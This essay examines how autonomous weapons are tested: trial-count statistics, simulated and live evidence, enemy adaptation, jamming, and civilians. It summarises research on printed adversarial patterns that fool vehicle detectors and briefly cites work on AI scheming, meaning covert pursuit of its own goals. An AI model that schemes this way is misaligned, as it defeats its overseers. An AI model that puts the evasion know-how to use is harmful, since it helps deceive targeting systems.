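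If none of the thousand runs produced an error, testers also can't estimate the correlation r from them, because the results don't vary. They have to take a figure from earlier trials or assume one. The formula was designed for estimating averages, so it is a rough guide when errors are rare and there are only ten scenarios.

### How many live shots programmes can afford

Real weapons programmes fire far fewer than 300 shots. The closest match to an autonomous weapon is the XM204, an American munition that soldiers place by hand and that detects, tracks and engages tracked vehicles by itself. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reported in *Terrain Shaping Obstacles (TSO)* that the Army had fired too few complete systems at realistic moving targets to estimate how often the weapon hits. More shots were due in early fiscal 2023, but DOT&E expected that it would still be unable to judge whether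 the weapon was effective. The Army later approved the XM204 for urgent release, which it announced in *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release*.

Missile programmes publish more test counts. The table shows the lowest failure rate each number of tests could have supported if every test had succeeded.

| Weapon | Live tests | Upper limit after a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
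| AARGM-ER, attempts up to the end of fiscal 2025 | 4 | 53% |
| LRASM 1.1, fiscal 2024 | 5 | 45% |
| Precision Strike Missile, final qualification tests | 8 | 31% |
| JASSM, one test series | 16 | 17% |
| JASSM-ER, initial operational test | 21 | 13% |

The records weren't perfect. DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* reports that the AARGM-ER, which homes in on radars, completed one of its three tests in fiscal 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Official* reported that the JASSM cruise missile succeeded in 15 of 16 shots, and Defense Daily quoted its maker's figure of 20 successes in 21 flights for the longer-range version. One failure in 21 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 21 percent, from 13 percent with no failures. Most of these failures, such as a missile breaking down in flight, also weren't the kind that matters here, which is selecting the wrong target.

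The LRASM is a more relevant case because it uses its own sensors to locate and identify a ship. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* describes a salvo of four missiles fired at a moving target in March 2024 and a single shot that July, all in benign conditions. The July shot yielded no lethality data because the instruments were faulty. The Navy had already fielded this version in November 2023.

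Cost and time are two reasons for such small numbers. Defense Mirror's *U S Navy Lockheed Execute Four Missile LRASM Flight Test* reported that 27 LRASMs cost $87.8 million in fiscal 2024, or about $3.3 million each. At that price, 300 shots would cost almost $1 billion and 30,000 nearly $98 billion. DOT&E's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)* reported that the Army took six months to complete its last eight qualification tests. At that pace, 300 tests would take almost 19 years.

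Cheap drones lower the cost of trials, and testers can find out what a weapon would have attacked without firing it. DOT&E wants the Navy to make more flights in which the AARGM-ER stays attached to its aircraft while its seeker runs. A drone that breaks off each dive before impact could inspect hundreds of vehicles in a day. But inspections on one flight share the same weather, light and camera, so their results are correlated, and separate flights are scarce. According to the National Academies, the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing flies a little over 1,900 test missions a year for all its projects. At that rate, 30,000 missions would take nearly 16 years.

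### Getting more from fewer trials

Testers can't run enough trials to cover every situation, so they try to choose the most informative ones. The Department of Defense estimates in its guidebook on autonomous systems that weather, terrain, clutter and enemy actions could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. It warns that repeating a trial under identical conditions shows little beyond how much the system's behaviour varies.

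In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions at once in a balanced pattern. Suppose they have 160 passes to find out how rain, trees, engine heat and vehicle type affect the armour-hunting drone. If they start from one standard scene and change one condition at a time, they have five scenes with 32 passes each, and each comparison is between two groups of 32. If they fly all 16 combinations ten times each, each comparison is between two groups of 80, because every pass counts towards all four comparisons. They also learn whether rain matters more among trees. With twenty conditions, they can fly only a small fraction of the combinations and have to assume that complicated interactions are weak. Designed experiments are good at showing what makes a drone better or worse on average, but much worse at finding an error that occurs once in a thousand passes.

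Combinatorial testing covers every pair of features in as few scenes as possible, and it saves more scenes as the number of features grows. Twenty features with two settings each combine in more than a million ways, yet eight well-chosen scenes contain every pair of settings. The method can miss faults that need three features at once. It also assumes that a fault occurs whenever its features are present, which is doubtful for a weapon that relies on machine learning. If wet camouflage nets make the drone attack a lorry 5 percent of the time, one pass will probably miss the problem, and testers need 59 passes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The eight scenes also aren't a random sample, so testers can't apply the rule of three to the results.

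Testers can also use software to search a simulation for failures. The program changes the light, angle or distance step by step towards scenes where the drone's confidence in its answer is lowest. It may find in an hour an error that runs with randomly chosen scenes would take weeks to find. But 40 failures found this way don't show how often the drone will fail, only where it is weak, because the program favours scenes where errors are more likely. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. The search also helps only if the real drone fails in roughly the same scenes as the simulated one, so testers should try some of the worst scenes live.

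The most tempting remedy is to pool live and simulated results. Analysts can do this with Bayesian statistics, starting with a prior, which states what they believed before the live trials, and updating it with each result. A simple version counts each simulated run as a fraction of a live one. Suppose testers have completed 60 live runs and 3,000 simulated ones, all without errors. If a simulated run counts as a tenth of a live run, the total is equivalent to 360 live runs, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.8 percent. If it counts as a hundredth, the total is equivalent to 90 and the limit is 3.3 percent. The limit would be 0.1 percent if simulated runs counted in full and 5 percent if they were ignored.

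The answer therefore depends mostly on how much weight testers choose to give simulated results. They can base that weight on how well the simulator has matched live results, but 60 live runs without a failure can't show whether the simulator misses an error that happens once in 500 runs. Checking the simulator was also difficult for the LRASM, because the Navy simulated harsher conditions than it could create on a range. DOT&E asked for more realistic live tests to check those simulations. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a review of methods for self-driving cars, describes a more cautious approach called conservative Bayesian inference. Analysts state only the prior beliefs they can defend, then use the most pessimistic estimate consistent with them. This seems the better choice for weapons, though it gives up much of the saving in live trials.

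### After the software changes

All these calculations assume that every trial tested the same weapon. If engineers retrain the drone's software after 300 clean runs, those runs tested a version that is no longer in use. Retraining the drone to recognise tanks in snow can change how it classifies lorries in sunshine, because the same network handles both. *Physical AI* points out that even changing how often a robot updates its commands alters the system under evaluation. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights, so it could not reasonably have counted those flights as 21 trials of one system.

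Regression testing, or rerunning old tests on the new version, recovers part of the evidence. Suppose the old software had 300 clean live runs, and testers then show both versions 3,000 recorded scenes from similar conditions. If the new version makes no wrong attack that the old one avoided, the rule of three puts the rate of such new errors below 0.1 percent. Adding this to the 1 percent limit from the live runs gives a limit of 1.1 percent for the new version. Confidence falls from 95 to about 90 percent because either limit could be wrong. The comparison takes only an afternoon of computing, but it is useful only if the developers haven't trained the new version on those scenes. Testers still need simulated or live flights to check how the drone manoeuvres.

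The collection should deliberately include rare cases. The Department of Defense warns that software that keeps learning during use can "forget" rare but important situations, and that tests of such software show only how it performs at the time of testing. For example, a drone that has encountered only tanks for a month may get worse at recognising ambulances.

How much retesting is practical depends on how fast the software changes. In its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Defense Science Board considers present methods generally adequate for recognising major military equipment, because such equipment changes slowly. The board contrasts this equipment with jammers against roadside bombs, which may need new software within days or hours, and with electronic warfare systems that adapt faster than people can react. It may have been too optimistic about target recognition, since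 an enemy can change its camouflage and decoys much faster than its vehicles.

### What failure rate is acceptable?

Some fields have set numerical standards for reliability. Aerospace engineers rate materials by the strength that 90 or 99 percent of samples will exceed, with 95 percent confidence. *DUCTILE* (2026), which applies this convention to AI agents in engineering, calculates that an agent would have to pass 29 trials in a row to meet the 90 percent level and 299 to meet the 99 percent level.

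For autonomous weapons, neither the American nor the British rules set a general figure. The Defense Science Board mentions "acceptable rates for false positives" in target recognition without giving one. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) urges officials to define acceptable failure rates, and suggests that warfighting may require conservative ones. It concerns scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing its own goals) rather than targeting, and concludes that the science can't yet support a precise threshold. It adds that the acceptable rate could be zero in some settings. But no finite number of trials without a failure can show that the rate is zero, so a zero standard would have to rest on something other than trial counts.

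Any error rate also needs a unit. A rate of 1 percent per vehicle inspected would mean about ten wrong attacks in the district with 990 civilian vehicles. A commander who would accept only a 1 in 100 chance of any wrong attack there needs a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per vehicle, and testers would need almost 300,000 independent inspections without an error to support it. Comparing the weapon with soldiers is not an easier standard, because combat records are too poor to show how often soldiers attack the wrong vehicle.

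In the United States, the senior officials who review a weapon before fielding make the choice in practice, or the service that owns the weapon does if it is exempt from that review. If they accept 300 clean inspections as enough for that district, they are in effect accepting a risk of up to about ten wrong attacks.

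## What do trials miss when the enemy can adapt?

Three hundred clean inspections support an error rate below 1 percent only if the scenes in a war resemble those in the trial, and an enemy can make them differ. A trial estimates a weapon's average performance against the enemy behaviour that testers included. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to expect adaptive adversaries, who look for the behaviour that the weapon handles worst and repeat it.

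### Average and worst-case performance

The army could set the armour-hunting drone to rely mostly on its ordinary camera, or to weight the camera and the heat sensor equally. The enemy could hide a tank's heat under insulating covers or its shape under nets. This table gives made-up figures for the share of tanks the drone finds.

| Sensor setting | Tanks with heat covers | Tanks under nets | Average | Worst case |
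|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly camera | 98% | 50% | 74% | 50% |
| Camera and heat equally | 70% | 66% | 68% | 66% |

Testers who try both disguises equally often and compare the averages will choose the first setting. But once the enemy notices that the tanks under nets survive, it will put nets on all of them. The drone will then find only half of the tanks, whereas the second setting would still have found two-thirds.

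The average also depends on the mix of disguises in the trial. If nine of the ten tanks on the range had heat covers and the tenth had a net, the first setting would score 93 percent. The testers might have used that mix only because those were the disguises they had.

Even the last column is optimistic, because it includes only the disguises that testers tried. A third disguise could only lower the worst case or leave it unchanged.

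No weapon would pass a test against everything an enemy might conceivably do. A fairer standard is a weapon's worst score against the disguises that an enemy could practically use and would probably discover. Disguises take money and time, and a crew that has to clear away heavy nets before driving off may prefer to risk going without them. To apply this standard, testers need some idea of how quickly people find a weapon's weaknesses.

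### The Marines and the robot

In one well-known case, Marines found ways to evade a detection system in a day. DARPA was developing software to detect people approaching a squad, as part of a programme called Squad X. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Paul Scharre tells the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the main details.

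In a DARPA test of software for detecting people, two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The software had learned to recognise people walking, and none of these Marines looked like that. If DARPA had tested it only on walking Marines, it might have scored very well.

Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't indicate what AI could do in 2023, and machine vision has improved since. Somersaulting 300 metres would also be riskier if someone might shoot. But the Marines found several weaknesses that six days of cooperative walking had not exposed, and they needed neither access to the code nor technical training to do it.

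In a June 2022 exercise in Germany, an American robotic vehicle called Project Origin got behind the opposing force's lines and laid smoke over a helicopter refuelling point, so the attack helicopters there couldn't take off. Breaking Defense's *Army’s robotic vehicle slipped behind ‘enemy’ lines in European exercise* quotes Major Cory Wallace, who worked on the Army's requirements for such vehicles, as saying that the Army needed a doctrine for defeating them. The programme's manager, Todd Willert, said the options were to attack the robot, its operator or the link between them.

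The robot therefore did well against soldiers who were still working out how to fight it. That is useful evidence about a first encounter, but the robot's advantage would probably shrink by the tenth. The vehicle also had an operator, so the exercise didn't test how a machine would choose targets.

### Patterns that mislead recognition software

Researchers have printed patterns that make software miss an object or detect it with less confidence. The patterns' success rates in physical tests range from 0 to 100 percent, and much of that variation may come from how the tests were set up.

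The perfect score comes from *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), which used a 3D-printed model car in front of photographs projected onto a whiteboard. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 percent against three families of software, using model vehicles at 1:18 scale. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. The "real-world tests" in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models. A 1:18 model photographed from 2 metres looks as large as a real car at 36 metres, but there is far less air between it and the camera, which doesn't shake as it would on a drone.

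In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) put printed decals on two model vehicles and photographed them from almost directly overhead. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of heights, the decals never hid a vehicle from the software. The researchers calculate an upper limit of 13 percent on the success rate, so the result is compatible with the 12 percent they had found in simulation. The limit may be higher because the 21 pairs came from only seven poses. If photographs of the same pose always gave the same result, it would be 35 percent.

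Shrestha and colleagues also found that the decals' success in simulation depended heavily on distance and angle. Against one program that outlines vehicles, the decal's success rate fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres, and it never worked when seen from more than 60 degrees off vertical. Against programs that draw boxes around vehicles, the decals succeeded in 3 to 7 percent of cases, and at least half of that effect came from having any object of that size on the vehicle. Researchers who don't test a plain object for comparison will therefore overestimate the effect of their pattern. The distinction matters less to a weapon's testers, because aplain board that fools a drone also reveals a weakness in it.

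The strongest outdoor evidence on vehicles comes from Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They put printed patterns on and around three real cars and filmed them from about 40 metres up, and from a drone at about 60 metres. The patterns reduced the detection software's confidence to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level, so a score of 90 percent for a plain car would fall to between 18 and 67 percent. Whether that would prevent a drone from attacking the car depends on the confidence level required for an attack.

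The pattern layout that worked best on screen was less effective outdoors than one that had looked weaker. On the street, it reduced the software's confidence to 43 and 75 percent of its original level in the two conditions tested, while the other layout reduced it to 20 to 34 percent. A test team that relied on digital images would have prepared for the layout that was less effective outdoors.

These findings hold for full-size cars outdoors at 40 to 60 metres, and the 40-metre tests included moving cars. For people, *VFACamou* (2026) reports that printed clothing kept working when a drone filmed the wearer outdoors from various angles and distances. These conditions still differ considerably from those of a weapon that searches from several hundred metres and then dives. Woo and Lee also had full access to the software they attacked, an older, publicly available program. Their results can't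 establish how often such patterns would defeat a military system, but they are a good reason to include targets with altered appearances in its trials.

### Striped trucks and dummy soldiers

In June 2026, photographs circulated of Russian lorries in the Ukraine war painted with white stripes and swirls, apparently to confuse drones that use AI to recognise vehicles. Todd Humphreys, quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), said that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in the training data, so the software may fail to recognise them.

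Nobody has published evidence of how well the stripes work. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, notes that they make a truck more conspicuous to people and may not affect infrared sensors. Developers could also train a drone to look for stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. AI experts interviewed by Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, thought that no vivid pattern would work for long. A trial with striped trucks might therefore be out of date within months, whatever its result. But the enemy may need little more than a few tins of paint for each new pattern, while the developers have to collect images, retrain the software and test it again.

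An enemy can also use decoys to attract attacks. Miller (2026) reported in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* that Russia has put dummy soldiers in trenches. In December, *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (Defense Express) described dummy weapons left in plain view near real ones that were much better hidden.

The same object can serve as a target surrogate or a decoy. A drone that dives on a mannequin or an inflatable tank during a trial has found its target, but the same dive in a war would waste the drone. Developers who keep improving a weapon's score against inflatable tanks may therefore be making it easier to deceive. To avoid this, they need to use real vehicles as targets and count attacks on inflatable ones as errors.

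Decoys can be effective even if they fool the defender only briefly. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, writes that Russia sends cheap, unarmed drones alongside armed ones, using reflectors to make the decoys look like armed drones on radar. According to media reports he cites, decoys made up half of some swarms. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. If a missile costs $300,000, the defender spends at least thirty times as much as the attacker on each decoy it shoots down with one. A trial that measured only the share of incoming drones shot down would miss this cost, because it would count each of those decoys as a success for the defender.

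Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has relevant experience and a commercial interest in decoys. He saw Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call, but he calls the effect of deception on target-classifying software a hypothesis. He expects a new decoy to be most likely to work the first time the software encounters it, before anyone has trained the software on confirmed examples.

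### Jamming in Ukraine and Alaska

Jamming is the clearest case of a gap between test ranges and war. Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022, and "everyone was having problems" with Russian jamming, according to Reuters interviews summarised by DroneXL (2025). Ukraine's security service stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 after they lost communications and missed targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets.

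A drone can do well on an American range and still fail this way, because few of those ranges have comparable jamming. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) ran into this problem in 2025 when it looked for somewhere to test cheap attack drones. Trent Emeneker, who led the search, most wanted to use Ukraine, but getting official approval proved unfeasible. Other countries had flight and radio restrictions similar to America's. DIU settled on a range near Fort Wainwright in Alaska, which had few neighbours to disturb and nearly 21 hours of daylight (Defense News, 2025).

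The Army unit's jammers had less effect on the first day than DIU had hoped. Much of the unit's equipment was more than 20 years old and designed for Iraq and Afghanistan. Testing against old equipment seems to be common. A 2021 National Academies report, quoted by Defense News, found that most tests used old threat systems, without the newer jammers whose software lets them change their behaviour quickly.

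Even so, on the second day, a drone made by AV (formerly AeroVironment) repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. Another, made by Dragoon, flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Both companies' drones were getting closer to their targets by the end of the four days, according to a second Defense News report. Emeneker said it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs.

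When a trial uses old jammers, a failure is more informative than a success. If a drone gets lost while a 20-year-old jammer is working against it, and jamming was the cause, a modern jammer would probably disrupt it at least as much. But if the drone gets through, its maker has learned little about how it would perform against the jamming in Ukraine.

Giving a drone more autonomy solves part of this problem. A weapon that chooses its own targets can keep going when it loses its radio link, but it still needs an accurate position. If false satellite signals lead it two kilometres off course, it may search a village instead of the woods it was sent to. Its recognition software may work exactly as it did in the trial, but it will be inspecting objects the commander never expected.

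Army Secretary Dan Driscoll announced plans for at least two domestic ranges with conditions like Ukraine's, according to CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing*. But some training against drones still included no jamming, partly because of domestic restrictions. The jamming event for companies at Camp Grayling was due in the week of 13 September 2026, according to the U.S. Army.

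### Why opposing forces are weaker than real enemies

Some opposing forces are formidable, but even skilled ones work under limits that a real enemy doesn't have. At the National Training Center in California, a full-time regiment plays the enemy against visiting brigades. Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026) reports that the brigades struggle with the regiment's jamming and AI-generated disinformation. The regiment also has a home advantage that few invaders would.

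Organisers need an exercise to continue on schedule. According to Breaking Defense, an Air Force officer said some years ago that crews of jamming aircraft had joined exercises at the organisers' request, only to be told "okay, knock it off" because they were too effective. Stopping the jamming makes sense if hundreds of people have come to practise something else, but it removes the part of the exercise in which the enemy wins.

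Safety rules also limit what trials show about how an enemy adapts. Jamming can disrupt airliners and nearby towns, so it needs permission from several authorities. The U.S. Army's *Northern Strike Brings Electromagnetic Warfare to the Front Lines* describes an exercise in which a defending squad had unusual freedom to jam whatever it liked. The attackers noticed, abandoned their radios, shouted to one another and took the building, so the defenders' best weapon lost much of its value in a single night. Neither side would have learned this under the usual restrictions.

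Secrecy also limits what trials can test. An army that knows how to blind a certain sensor may not want to demonstrate the method where foreign satellites, or thousands of its own soldiers, can watch. The weapon then completes the trial without facing the countermeasure its own side considers most dangerous.

Time and access probably matter most. If one new disguise in a hundred defeats a weapon, an opposing force that tries five in an exercise has about a 5 percent chance of finding one that works, while an enemy that tries 300 has about a 95 percent chance. The rule of three uses the same arithmetic, but here each further trial improves the enemy's chance of success.

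A real enemy can run its own trials on captured software. In August 2026, Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of a Russian drone that had chosen its own target and killed three people. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that the recognition software was unencrypted and readable. With a working copy, engineers could test thousands of altered pictures in an evening without risking any vehicles. Opposing forces in exercises seldom get the other side's code, though an army could provide it. Encryption would make this harder for an enemy, who could still learn by watching which vehicles the drones attack.

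### Can a determined red team close the gap?

Defenders of exercises can reply that organisers choose most of these limits. Organisers could give a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system, months to work, a copy of the software and a reward for every failure it finds. The Marines' success supports this reply, since eight people with one day and the prospect of winning a game did more to expose the robot's weaknesses than six days of walking.

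The results of the Alaska trial were more mixed. The jamming crews had improved by the end of the second day, partly because they had switched from jamming the drones' control links to jamming satellite navigation, which suited their equipment better. They were also learning which devices worked in which situations. But their jammers were 20 years old, and practice could not make up for the lack of modern Russian equipment.

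The Army tried a larger version at an exercise called Ivy Mass, where it combined jamming, cyberattacks and interference with satellite navigation against a division's network. A general told Breaking Defense that many of the soldiers were facing electronic warfare for the first time in their careers. According to the U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat*, the specialists playing the enemy tried to cause as much disruption as they could, and the frustrated soldiers developed new defences. The soldiers also had to accept that destroying the nearest jammer wouldn't solve the problem, because a real enemy would have many more. A weaker red team with one jammer could have taught them that destroying it was enough.

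In at least one case, a hard test seems to have predicted success in war. Brandon Tseng of Shield AI said that the company's V-BAT reconnaissance drone flew within 1,000 metres of jammers in June 2024 without being affected. GovExec (2024) reported that sceptics in NATO and the United States still insisted on a battlefield trial. Tseng later told Congress that the drone had succeeded on the battlefield, and a Ukrainian operator supported his account.

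This is encouraging evidence for tough jamming tests, though it comes from one drone and largely from its maker. It applies less well to target recognition, because a red team with the right equipment can reproduce a known jammer's signal fairly accurately but has no comparable way to reproduce a disguise the enemy hasn't invented yet.

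## What do trials miss when civilians are absent?

A red team can reproduce an enemy's jamming fairly well, but it can't reproduce a town's residents, and few published trials of autonomous weapons seem to have tried. Without civilians on the range, testers may measure the wrong ability, because whether people are lawful targets often depends on their actions rather than their appearance.

### What a range leaves out

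The most obvious difference is how close together people stand. Ten volunteers spread across a field give a camera ten clear outlines, but people in a bread queue partly block one another from view. Recognition software may then merge two of them into one or attribute a soldier's rifle to the woman standing next to him.

Civilians vary more than any test team is likely to plan for. They push prams, carry ladders, ride three to a motorcycle and wear old army jackets because they are cheap. Some carry guns to protect a shop or a herd. A trial with twenty unarmed volunteers in T-shirts includes almost none of this variation.

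Frightened civilians can move a lot like soldiers. They run in groups, crouch behind walls and crawl into ditches, and some run towards an explosion because a relative is there. Volunteers can act this out, but they know the drone is unarmed and will probably run where the organisers told them to.

Children are even harder to include in trials, since few parents or ethics committees would let a drone dive towards a child. A six-year-old is about as tall as a soldier kneeling to shoot, so the two fill a similar number of pixels from far away. Testers can use child-sized mannequins, but these can't reproduce behaviour such as chasing a ball or picking up a toy gun.

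### When legal status depends on conduct

Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it by surrendering or being badly wounded. A lawful target and a protected person can therefore look the same in a picture.

| What the camera sees | Possibly a lawful target | Possibly protected |
|---|---|---|
| A man with a rifle | A fighter on patrol | A farmer guarding his animals |
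| A soldier lying still | A sniper in position | A casualty who has stopped fighting |
| Soldiers with their arms raised | Troops holding their rifles above a river | Troops surrendering |
| A pickup truck driving fast | Fighters moving ammunition | A family on the way to hospital |

Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, quotes a 2010 report by Philip Alston, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, in which he wrote that soldiers must make these judgements in a context "not readily susceptible of categorization". Brehm sees some room for autonomous weapons where the law of war allows attacks on whole categories of target. But she argues that people must keep active control over each attack, within limits of time and space that let them notice when circumstances change.

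Tests of recognition software usually give each object a single label. If a tester labels someone a fighter for the whole afternoon, the trial can show whether the software recognises a uniform or a gun, but not whether it notices a surrender. Suppose a drone classifies a man as a fighter at 10:14:03, he drops his rifle and raises his hands two seconds later, and the drone reaches him at 10:14:09. The run counts as a success with a single label, but as an attack on a surrendering man if the testers label each moment. They can then ask why four seconds weren't enough for the drone to break off.

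Timed labels don't help when the video doesn't show what makes someone a civilian or a fighter. If one video shows a farmer with a rifle and another shows a fighter who looks and moves exactly like him, software that has only the videos to go on can't classify both correctly. The law requires treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so the correct response to both is to hold fire or ask an operator. A trial that scores the software on finding fighters would mark it down for either response.

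Experts may disagree about some scenes. Testers could have several lawyers label each scene independently, then report results for the disputed scenes separately, since a high score on those means little.

### Why proportionality has no answer key

Proportionality is harder to test than distinction, because the law gives no common unit for civilian deaths and military advantage. The advantage also changes with the situation. Destroying a rocket launcher may matter far more on the morning of a river crossing than a week later, even though the launcher and the people near it look the same. If six of ten experienced officers would approve an attack and four would refuse, testers have no correct answer to score the weapon against.

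Testers can still check parts of the proportionality judgement without civilians present. A drone might count two people beside a launcher and miss seven more under a roof, and testers on a range can measure that error exactly. They can also check that its decisions are consistent. If the drone declines to attack when it expects to kill three civilians, it shouldn't attack when it expects to kill five and everything else is the same. Testers can include extreme cases that nearly everyone would judge the same way, such as killing twenty people to destroy an empty lorry. A weapon that passed all of these tests could still make decisions in close cases that many commanders would reject, so a person has to set the limits in advance and take responsibility for them.

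### One classifier on a range and in a town

Even when the labels are clear, a trial with too few civilians can mislead. The desert trial, for example, had only ten trucks. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians. The table compares its results for 1,000 people on a test range, where half are fighters, and 1,000 people in a town, where 2 percent are. It inspects each person once.

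| | Range | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 500 | 20 |
| Civilians present | 500 | 980 |
| Fighters flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Civilians flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Fighters as a share of those flagged | 95% | 28% |

The classifier is equally accurate on the range and in the town. It flags 95 percent of fighters and 5 percent of everyone else, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 19. On the range, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 19 to 1. In the town, they start at 1 to 49 and rise only to 19 to 49, so most of the people it flags there are civilians.

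The classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.1 percent of civilians, a fiftieth of its present rate, for 95 percent of the people it flags in the town to be fighters. By the rule of three, testers would need almost 3,000 independent encounters with civilians without an error to support that figure.

The 5 percent error rate may depend on who took part in the trial. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of civilians with empty hands but 40 percent of those carrying a long tool. If 8 percent of the civilians in the trial carry tools, the overall rate is 5 percent. In a farming town at harvest time, half the civilians might carry them. The overall rate would then be 21 percent, and only about 8 percent of the people flagged would be fighters. Testers should therefore report error rates for separate groups, including those that are hard to classify.

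A drone that circles for an hour also sees the same people many times. If its errors were independent, a civilian it inspected 14 times would have about an even chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. In practice the errors are correlated, so the risk grows more slowly. Even so, a trial in which the drone passes each person once will probably understate the risk.

### Role-players, recorded footage and simulated crowds

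Armies train soldiers in mock villages, where hired role-players act as shopkeepers, officials and bystanders. They could also test autonomous weapons there, and role-players, unlike mannequins, can argue, hide or change sides partway through. No military seems to have published results from such a trial.

The drone has to break off its dive early to keep the role-players safe, so the trial doesn't capture what happens when someone comes round a corner in the final seconds. Organisers who hire refugees for realism may make them relive what they fled. The cameras record everyone's faces, so role-players should know beforehand whether developers will keep the recordings to train other software.

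Trials also use too few role-players to support a claim of a very low error rate. If 50 people each meet the drone 20 times, testers have 1,000 encounters, but the same faces, clothes and gaits recur, as do the buildings. With a correlation of 0.2 between encounters with the same person, the 1,000 encounters provide only as much information as about 208 independent ones. Even a perfect record would then support only a claim that the error rate is below about 1.4 percent, which is much weaker than the 0.1 percent that the town requires.

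Recorded footage solves the problem of too little data. InternetUA, citing DefenseScoop, reported that Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone video from Ukraine to its library for training military AI. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, stressed that the footage is real, not simulated or filmed in a controlled environment.

Real combat footage probably isn't a fair sample of civilian life, because drones mostly film places where their operators expect to find soldiers, and many residents have left the front line. The labels may also be circular. If an annotator marks a man as a fighter because an operator attacked him, software that learns from the label will repeat the operator's mistakes and score well for doing so. The people on film never agreed to take part, and some are dying. Blurring faces protects them a little, though it may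 also remove details the software needs.

Simulated crowds raise fewer ethical problems, because nobody is in danger and testers can simulate children. But a programmer still has to guess how people react to a drone overhead. Developers can base the crowd on real people's phone locations, but they then learn where those people live and pray. If they invent the crowd's behaviour instead, they may make ordinary behaviour in another country look suspicious.

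US Northern Command runs Falcon Peak, a series of exercises in finding and stopping hostile drones, and held the fourth in September 2026 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the next will take place in a dense, busy city. Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, the command's director of operations, said collateral damage would be the main concern there, but gave no date or city.

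That exercise could show where debris falls and how buildings interfere with sensors, which the runway at Yuma could not. It will provide little evidence about telling fighters from civilians, because the targets are drones. An American city in peacetime is also a poor model of a city under attack, whose residents behave differently when they hear a drone.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times, relying on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined the wreckage, reported on 24 August that software on the drone had chosen its final target. Other outlets mostly repeat that report.

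Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the evidence. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model, and flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could steer them. Inside the drone, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted data included terrain images and code that, the investigators said, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

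According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, operators launched a drone towards a petrol station, where software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks was to choose the exact aim point. Before reaching the station, the drone failed to clear a block of flats, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026). The missing antenna and the radio silence would also fit a drone that was only following a programmed route. The code is much stronger evidence of autonomy, but the public has only the Ukrainian side's description of it. Although the Times reporters photographed Nvidia computers inside two other drones, their article doesn't show the wreckage of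 the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), but that doesn't show what the computer did on 6 July.

It is also unclear how much the operators decided. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that they "selected a target category, not a victim", but The Insider reports that they directed the drone to a specific petrol station. If so, the software chose which object to hit at a place people had selected, and descriptions of the drone as guided entirely by AI are exaggerated.

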